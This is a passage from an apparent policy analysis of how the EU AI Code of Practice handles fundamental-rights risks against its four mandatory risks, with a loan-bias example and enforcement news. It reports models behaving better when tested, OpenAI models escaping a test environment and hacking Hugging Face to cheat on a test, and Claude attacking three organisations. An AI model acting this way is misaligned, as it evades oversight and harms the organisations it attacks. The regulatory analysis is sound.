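### The sources of risk that mention rights

Appendix 1.3 lists what might give rise to a systemic risk. It covers 14 model capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 other factors, such as how a company releases its model. In his August 2025 talk, Campos recommended these lists and said they were the best he had seen.

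Several entries concern rights:

- **Capabilities.** One entry covers capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".
- **Propensities.** These include discriminatory bias, disregard for fundamental rights, and "lawlessness", which includes acting without reasonable regard for people's legally protected interests.
- **Other factors.** These include the number of businesses and people using the model, the vulnerability of the social environment, and the use of a model for work it is not suited to.

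The entry under capabilities may be the most useful to the rights-focused side, because the test for a systemic risk is about capabilities. If a new model can infer a person's religion or sexuality from a few ordinary messages, a company can hardly claim that the privacy risk is unrelated to the model's capabilities. The case for bias is weaker, because the drafters classify it as a propensity, as they did in the second draft, and a tendency that old and new models share is hard to describe as specific to advanced capabilities.

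Hacker and colleagues read too much into these lists. They write that the mention of discrimination in Appendices 1.1 and 1.3 appears to support their view that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, and that the Code recognises hallucinations as a potential systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. But Appendix 1.3 lists hallucination as a potential source of risk. A company has to consider whether a model's tendency to invent facts could lead to a systemic risk, and it can decide that it does not.

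### The four risks on the mandatory list

Appendix 1.4 defines the four specified risks. The drafters say they chose them by considering the types, nature and sources of risk and by taking international approaches into account, but they don't show how each risk met these criteria or why others didn't. International approaches alone do little to explain the choice, since the G7's Hiroshima code also names bias and breaches of privacy.

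The entry on manipulation changed again and now covers the strategic distortion of people's "behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is a large population or a few high-stakes decision-makers. The drafters added that such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights", including by exploiting people because of protected characteristics. It was doubtful whether the third draft covered a campaign to mislead voters, but the final text clearly does.

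This is the only place where fundamental rights appear on the mandatory list, and its scope is narrow. It would cover a chatbot that exploits an ethnic minority's fears to influence their votes, but not a model that quietly gives members of the same minority lower credit ratings, because the ratings aren't an attempt to change what anyone thinks or does.

### Loss of control and discrimination, step by step

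Suppose a company is about to release a new model in the top class. Banks in several EU countries plan to use it to summarise loan applications and recommend a decision. Outside researchers have shown that the company's previous model recommended refusal more often for applicants from one ethnic minority than for others with identical finances. The company's engineers have noticed that the new model sometimes behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it.

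The engineers' finding is relevant to loss of control because the drafters count deception among the ways people might lose the ability to direct a model. But the company would have to assess loss of control even without that finding, so it goes straight to writing scenarios.

For discrimination, the company starts with Measure 2.1's three steps.

Appendix 1.1 includes non-discrimination among its examples, and the researchers' study is information about a similar model, so the company has no good reason to leave discrimination off its list of risks.

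To analyse the risk, the company looks for its sources and finds discriminatory bias, a large number of business users, and perhaps an ability to infer ethnicity from an applicant's history. The risk fits several of the contributing characteristics, though it fits speed less well. It increases with reach, and a refused loan can lead to other hardships. The harm may also be hard to reverse, since a family that misses the chance to buy a home can't simply apply again a year later.

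Unfair lending easily meets the third essential characteristic of a systemic risk, because every bank that uses the model inherits the fault. It meets the second because it does economic harm. Hacker and colleagues would also count non-economic harm, because they read the "Union market" as a space that EU law has constructed and that includes fundamental rights.

The remaining condition is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The company runs the same matched applications through the new model, the previous one and a cheaper model from a competitor. If the new model treats the minority markedly worse than the other two do, or treats it worse by using an ability they lack, the risk qualifies. If all three models show about the same gap, even a large one, the company can conclude that the risk is not specific to those capabilities and stop there.

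The Code does not expressly require this comparison. The company must analyse the risk's "relevant characteristics", but it must run full model evaluations only for risks it has already identified as systemic. A less careful company might therefore rely on published studies to decide whether the risk is systemic, without testing its new model for bias.

The decision has large consequences:

| Duty | Loss of control | Discrimination, if the company finds it systemic | Discrimination, if the company rules it out |
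|---|---|---|---|
| Write risk scenarios | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test the model, model the risk and estimate its probability and severity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set criteria for an acceptable risk | Measurable risk tiers | Risk tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit | No |
| Bring in independent evaluators | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, with the same exceptions | No |
| Hold back the model until the risk is acceptable | Yes | Yes | No |
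| Report to the AI Office | Results, evidence and reasons for release | Results, evidence and reasons for release | Only the process used to identify risks |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, within five days if the model copies itself out of the company's systems | Yes, within 15 days for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Same |

### What happens if discrimination qualifies

Once a company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has nearly the same duties for it as for loss of control. The one formal difference is in the criteria for acceptable risk. For the four mandatory risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on capabilities. For any other systemic risk, tiers are the default, but a company may set "other appropriate" criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. In the third draft, tiers for these other risks were optional.

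The exception fits discrimination well, because the final text requires tiers to be based on capabilities and bias is a propensity. The bank model's provider might instead set a maximum gap in approval rates between matched applicants. It would have to justify the figure and include a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests.

The drafters also dropped the compulsory "unacceptable" tier for every risk, including weapons. A company now has to define at least one tier that its model has not reached and explain why the risks at the model's present level are acceptable. ALLAI welcomed the change because earlier drafts required a company to act only if it expected its model to reach the unacceptable tier without effective safeguards, and by then a dangerous model might be well advanced. The change also removed a precedent for the red line that CDT had wanted for fundamental rights.

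The evaluation rules require teams to have expertise in the particular risk as well as technical skill, so biosecurity specialists would not be enough to test for discrimination. The Code suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Companies must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an evaluation tested for discrimination in loan recommendations, officials could read some of those recommendations themselves.

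If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it can't release the model. It might filter the training data, retrain the model, or forbid banks to use the model for lending, and then assess the risk again. The preamble lets companies match their scrutiny to the risk, so the work on discrimination need not be as extensive as the work on nerve agents. This weakens the complaint that companies could not have afforded a longer list of risks.

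### What remains if it does not

A company that rules out discrimination as a systemic risk still has a few duties. Its Model Report to the AI Office must describe how it identified risks of the five types. It must also keep a record of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks for it. The Code does not expressly require the company to list each risk it rejected and explain why. A brief account of the process could satisfy the wording, and the AI Office would have to ask if it wanted more detail.

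The AI Office may also learn of the decision too late to prevent a biased model from reaching the banks. Signatories must give it the Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. In some cases, they can send an interim version and delay the full report by up to 15 business days. Torchio and Goodger call this approach dangerous because regulators may discover a new risk only once the model is available. They want companies to share interim reports before release.

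For its most capable models, a company must normally reassess the risks and update the Model Report every six months. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, and it doesn't need to update the report if the model has not changed. Serious incidents and major changes in how people use a model can also require an update. If several banks reported biased refusals a year after release, the company would have trouble defending its original analysis.

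A company that ruled out discrimination in good faith could still breach Article 55, because following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### A compromise that favours one side

Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise, at least for now. The rights-focused side got a duty to look for rights harms, with strong consequences if a company finds one to be systemic. The catastrophe-focused side got four risks that every signatory must address. Other catastrophic harms, such as non-cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, can be covered through the longer route.

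The capabilities test therefore applies unevenly. It covers every kind of harm in principle, but most catastrophic harms are exempt in practice because they are on the mandatory list, while discrimination, privacy, CSAM and NCII are always subject to it. CSAM is probably the least likely to meet the test, because much weaker models can already produce it.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in drafting the chapter. They didn't say which decisions they meant, though the mention of legal constraints is consistent with their earlier explanation that the Act had led them to shorten the mandatory list. They still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, and recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every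 two years.

### The last-minute changes

Some of the strongest objections were to changes made to the text in the final weeks. After a Commission presentation showed that the drafters had deleted public transparency, the European Writers' Council and several human-rights and civil-rights organisations urged Virkkunen to restore it.

Members of the European Parliament from several parties then sent the Commission written questions. On 9 July, they objected to the "last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). Andrews names Benifei, McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak among them. The members also complained that the Commission had not consulted Parliament about significant changes, although most providers had reportedly received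 the full final draft.

The complaint about public transparency is harder to support than the one about procedure, because the version published the next day includes a public transparency measure. Either the drafters restored part of what they had deleted, or the MEPs were objecting to how little was left. The measure requires companies to publish summaries of their Safety and Security Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is as safe as an earlier one.

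The published summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to explain which risks the company ruled out. Researchers and campaign groups could therefore read the summary for the bank model without learning that the company had considered bias.

Torchio and Goodger also list whistleblower protection and a requirement to assess the adequacy of companies' measures among the late losses, but some of both survived. Companies must still assess whether their own frameworks are adequate, at least once a year after they release a model. The text now gives not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture", which is much weaker than a separate commitment. The chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged that legal gaps remained and asked the AI Office to set up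 a dedicated reporting channel that allows anonymous communication.

*European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that independent external evaluation is mandatory in the final version, despite earlier discussions about removing it. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. ALLAI objected to the exemption for similar models because two models with the same design can pose different risks, depending on who uses them and how.

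### How participants received it

Benifei and McNamara, who co-chair the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act, welcomed the Code although they had challenged its late changes. In Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, they call it a "compromise" and a necessary first layer of protection, but worry about how the Commission and companies would implement it. They acknowledged the pressure from lobbying and geopolitics, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, a news item from a civil-society project on digital policy. They still thought the drafters had balanced the demands of industry and civil society, including on fundamental rights, and they called on every provider to sign the whole Code.

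Their two positions are compatible, since even politicians who wanted a stronger text needed companies to sign this one. In a statement that Andrews quotes, Benifei argued that providers had obtained "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. He also said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. In their letter, though, the MEPs argued that the Code still narrowed the scope of the Act.

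Rights-focused organisations disagreed about how much they had won. WITNESS thought the new approach to systemic risk was clearer and more comprehensive, and would prevent providers from ignoring certain risks. It also welcomed the inclusion of democratic integrity and human rights alongside technical thresholds, but wanted a stronger requirement for outside evaluation.

ALLAI went further, writing that the final text "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary". Torchio and Goodger also welcomed the end of the hierarchy between systemic risks. Both are right about the stages after a company has identified a risk as systemic, when every type of risk gets much the same treatment. But they overlook the identification stage. The drafters removed the label "other" risks, but a company still has to assess loss of control in every case and discrimination only if that risk passes the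 test.

Torchio and Goodger also ask that a future revision add discrimination to the appendix. Appendix 1.1 already lists "non-discrimination" among its examples, so the addition would have to go in Appendix 1.4 to make a difference.

Safety researchers had fewer reservations about the choice of risks. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and emerging technology, judged that the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing. It valued the requirement to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, which makes it harder for a company to relax its standards when it wants to release a model. It mainly criticised how little of the resulting documents the public would see. That is also a problem for anyone checking how companies handle discrimination.

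Industry groups considered the text too strict. In a press release that Andrews cites, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the text overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the scope of the Act. He accepted that the safety measures had become simpler but thought some copyright provisions had got worse.

Hacker and colleagues gave the most critical reading, finding fundamental rights "conspicuously absent" from the specified risks. In their view, large-scale discrimination and systematic false information could threaten society and democratic institutions on a scale comparable to those risks. They accept that rights harms can still be addressed through Measure 2.1, but they consider this route indirect and doubt whether companies and the AI Office will use it when the Code so clearly focuses on the four specified risks.

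## How companies and the AI Office have applied the Code

Rights-focused groups had predicted that providers would not assess risks to fundamental rights unless the Code named them. The public documents of three large signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, fit that prediction so far. All three companies cover the four risks on the mandatory list, or close equivalents, and none names discrimination, privacy violations, CSAM or NCII as a further systemic risk. Anthropic does study discrimination and child safety, but outside its compliance framework.

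### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, when Euronews counted 26 companies. The list has since become shorter. Accexible, for example, appears in an April 2026 copy of the Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but not in the September version. The September version lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

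Companies that sign the whole Code also sign the Safety and Security chapter, but the chapter applies only to those with a model in the stricter class. The chairs had expected 5 to 15 such companies. Most of the 21 signatories, including the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have nothing to do under the chapter yet.

Elon Musk's xAI is the only company that chose to sign just part of the Code. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign that chapter. It has not signed the transparency and copyright chapters, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties in those areas. TechInformed reports that xAI criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". xAI thus accepted the list of systemic risks but refused the copyright rules, which fits the earlier account that industry resisted the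 copyright rules most strongly.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories, and DeepSeek had still not signed by September 2026. The worry that DeepSeek might sign the Code and then ignore bias in its models has therefore not been tested.

The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Meta did not sign, so the Commission has to judge it directly under Article 55, which does not contain the Code's list of four risks. In theory, this leaves Meta more exposed on discrimination than signatories are, because the Commission could ask why Meta had not assessed it and Meta could not cite the Code's procedure in reply. But the Commission's guidelines lean towards the narrow reading of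 systemic risk, so Meta would have a defence.

### What the public frameworks cover

Each signatory describes its general approach to systemic risks in a Safety and Security Framework, and explains in Model Reports how it applies that approach to each model. Signatories send these documents to the AI Office and publish summaries at most.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one of these summaries. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, almost ten months after signing the Code, and presented it as a response to both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Anthropic had published its own version, the Frontier Compliance Framework, the previous December. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) ties it to the Californian law, and the company added in a later overview that it also serves "other regulatory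 requirements". A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the framework Google DeepMind was using in November 2025.

| Document | Risks it covers | Systemic risks beyond the four | Discrimination, privacy, CSAM and NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | The four on the mandatory list | None named | Not among its risk categories; privacy comes up as part of data security |
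| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | The four, with AI sabotage alongside loss of control | None named | Not among its risk categories; the company studies discrimination and child safety separately |
| Google DeepMind's framework (as of November 2025) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment | None named, since the Code puts the last two under loss of control | Not among its risk categories |

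OpenAI's definition of systemic risk helps explain the gap. The company looks for "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Those figures closely follow the Californian law's definition of a catastrophic risk. Discrimination rarely happens in a single incident. In a hypothetical case where a biased model overcharges 500,000 borrowers by $3,000 each, the losses total $1.5 billion, but they come from separate decisions, each far below the threshold.

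OpenAI's definition of systemic risk introduces its figures with the word "including", so it does not formally exclude slower harms. But an employee using this definition to look for systemic risks would be unlikely to identify discrimination. The Code has a wider scope and lists fundamental rights among five types of risk to consider. OpenAI's account of how it identifies risks mentions internal research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments, but not the five types.

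METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the final Code, shows how a company could give a fuller public account of how it selects risks. The imaginary AI developer in the template reviews all five of the Code's types of risk. It always selects the four mandatory risks, and selects others using criteria such as whether they stem from its models' advanced capabilities and could have a large effect on society. Bias is one of the model tendencies it considers. It also promises to explain in its model cards, the documents published with each model, which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one.

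METR, which works mainly on catastrophic risks, gave its explanation in only a few paragraphs. Its examples of further risks include concentration of power and threats to freedom of expression, but not discrimination. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published similar explanations, outsiders could see whether the rights groups were correct.

The public documents can't show that anyone skipped Measure 2.1, the Code's procedure for finding further risks. A company could have put discrimination on its list of possible risks, tested for it, found the bias no worse than in weaker models, and told the AI Office so in a Model Report. From outside, that company looks the same as one that never considered discrimination. Under the preamble of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled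 out" with simpler ones. Only the AI Office can check whether a company has conclusively ruled out discrimination as a systemic risk.

### What naming a risk achieved for manipulation

Some companies had left manipulation out of their policies before the Code required them to cover it, so it gives a rough idea of what would have happened if the drafters had also named discrimination.

Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks still has no threshold for manipulation, although its compliance framework covers it. According to Anthropic's July 2026 overview, the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. OpenAI's own policy did not list manipulation either when the Future of Life Institute recorded its categories in November 2025. Those categories were biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement,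 with long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks marked for further study. Six months later, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework had a section on manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so the Code is the most likely reason that both companies added it.

Two companies left a risk out when they could choose, and added it once they had signed a text that named it. This is better evidence for the rights groups' prediction than anything the companies have published about rights. There is little reason to think the companies would have treated discrimination differently.

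OpenAI has done much less on manipulation than on cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It sets out three tiers for each of those three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best dealt with by monitoring after release. Microsoft had made a similar argument in April 2025, when it tried to have manipulation removed from the mandatory list of risks.

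The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. Judging by the public summary, OpenAI does not yet meet that requirement for manipulation, although the full framework may go further. A provider that had to assess discrimination could make the same argument, that the harm depends on the product, appears only in use and needs more research. Putting discrimination on the mandatory list would therefore have forced companies to write about it, but might not have forced them to set a limit.

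### Work on rights harms outside the Code

In its overview, Anthropic separates catastrophic risks from other areas that it also studies, including "societal impacts like representation and discrimination", child safety and election integrity. It researches discriminatory outputs and brings in outside experts to test how its models handle topics covered by its usage policy. Companies have plenty of reasons to do such work without the Code, including criminal law, customers and their reputation, so the 5Rights slogan that "not recognising risks means not mitigating them" is too strong.

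This work involves no commitment to the AI Office. If Anthropic has not identified discrimination as a systemic risk, the Code does not stop it from releasing a model that treats job applicants differently according to their dialect, even if it knows about the problem. It could also stop testing for bias next year without breaking its commitments as a signatory. The company has revised its voluntary standards at short notice before, for example when it narrowed a security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.

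A provider may thoroughly filter child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of its training data, but the Safety and Security chapter does not require it to tell the AI Office how well the filter works unless the provider has found CSAM to be a systemic risk.

Companies often use "privacy" to refer to how they handle customer data, whereas CDT Europe was concerned about models memorising personal details in training. OpenAI's framework mentions a privacy programme that protects customer data, and Anthropic explains how customers can keep their conversations out of training. Good handling of customer data does little to address memorisation.

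Some omissions are reasonable. Anthropic's model, Claude, accepts images but produces only text and speech, so it can't itself generate a fake nude photograph. Unlike a provider whose model generates images, Anthropic would have a good case for ruling out most of the risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) after a short analysis.

### The images made with Grok

xAI is a provider of that kind. Around the start of 2026, people used its chatbot Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent, many of them on the social network X. xAI had signed the one chapter of the Code that gives CSAM and NCII as examples of harms to consider.

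In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), to find out whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform.

The Commission's choice of the DSA is weak evidence of whether it thought the Code applied. It could not fine model providers under the AI Act until August 2026, so in January the DSA gave it stronger powers regardless of what the Code required. It is also unclear whether the Code's chapter would have covered the images. Grok's image generator might not count as a model with systemic risk, and xAI could have argued that much weaker image generators do the same damage.

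The case supports the chairs' side of the argument, since another law did apply. It also supports the rights-focused side, because that law applied only due to X's size, and the investigation began after people had been harmed.

Putting non-consensual intimate imagery on the mandatory list would not necessarily have prevented this. The DSA already requires a very large platform to assess its risks before it adds a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. X therefore had a binding duty to consider such images beforehand, and people still made them. Naming the risk in a voluntary code might have led xAI to assess it better, or only to write a document that changed nothing. The ban that took effect in December 2026 is a more direct remedy.

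### Meetings and guidance for signatories

Before August 2026, the AI Office worked with companies mostly through discussion. Signatories meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to keep their application of the Code consistent. One meeting dealt with forecasting and harmful manipulation. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the meeting of 17 July 2026, which had three main topics:

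- **Monitoring after release.** The AI Office explained how data on the way people use a model can improve a company's assessment of systemic risks.
- **"Marginal-risk" clauses.** Some frameworks let a company press ahead with more capable models if competitors release potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.
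- **Copyright.** Signatories have to help rightsholders find out which web crawlers they use and whether the crawlers obey instructions not to copy a site.

None of these topics covers discrimination, privacy or sexual-abuse imagery. The first could still help address them, for example by revealing bias in a chatbot's careers advice that isn't visible in any single conversation.

The Commission has also begun to publish detailed interpretations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) covers Commitment 8, under which a company decides who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking its systemic risks. It examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist.

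No similar report on identifying risks appears to have been published with it. One would help the rights-focused side more than anything else the Commission could easily publish. It would apply the same three methods of interpretation to the word "specific" in Measure 2.1's test, so companies would know whether bias counts when an advanced model makes it considerably worse, or only when weaker models don't show it.

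### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and seek fines. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that a unit of 36 people would do this work. A unit that small has to choose what to work on, and two accidents that summer largely determined its priorities.

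In July, sixteen months after Hugging Face asked the chairs to take loss of control off the mandatory list, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

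The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers and who therefore probably saw some of the requests, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week, which is consistent with Monday the 24th. Articles that mention October refer to later questions about the two accidents.

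Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests covered the following subjects:

- how companies protect their models, and the buildings that house them, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release;
- how they comply with copyright law, a question that went to more than 30 companies.

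The Commission did not write to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Those questions are not public, and one may have been about how a company identifies its risks. Virkkunen described nothing that concerns discrimination, privacy or sexual-abuse imagery. The EU Charter protects intellectual property, so copyright is a fundamental right of sorts, but it was not part of the dispute over the list.

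OpenAI and Anthropic then had to answer further questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated their cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of the Euronews report. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

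The Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It may struggle to make a case, because the Act exempts research and both accidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the accidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers this.

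The AI Office has looked at security first, so sixteen months after the duties began, none of its published steps has tested whether a signatory looked for harms to fundamental rights. It would be unfair to attribute this to a bias against those rights, since a regulator with a small staff and two real break-ins to explain would start with security under almost any list of risks.

### Where the Commission's work on rights is going

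The Commission's published work on fundamental rights focuses on organisations that use AI systems. In November 2026, it asked for comments on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. The AI Office wrote the template with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. This focus matches the chairs' intention in March 2025 to leave rights harms largely to the rules on AI systems.

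Rights-focused groups are now better placed to argue for changes to the Code. On 16 November, the Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests under the Act, elected two co-chairs for the next two years. One is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, who co-wrote one of the fullest arguments for putting discrimination on the Code's mandatory list of risks. The Forum can advise but can't change the Code, and the first subjects it discussed as possible work were AI companions and AI agents.

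The safety organisations The Future Society and Pour Demain, which had signed the joint letter on rights, wrote to EU leaders in the autumn with the French group CeSIA to ask for full enforcement. Their examples were cyberattack and loss of control. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify it. Verification matters for rights as well as safety, because a company's finding that discrimination is not systemic is one of those declarations.

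The AI Office has opened channels through which people could submit evidence against such a finding. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for downstream providers to report problems. A company that makes a hiring tool and discovers that a model scores speakers of a dialect lower can now tell the AI Office directly. If the AI Office passed that evidence on, signatories would have to consider it when they next listed possible systemic risks.
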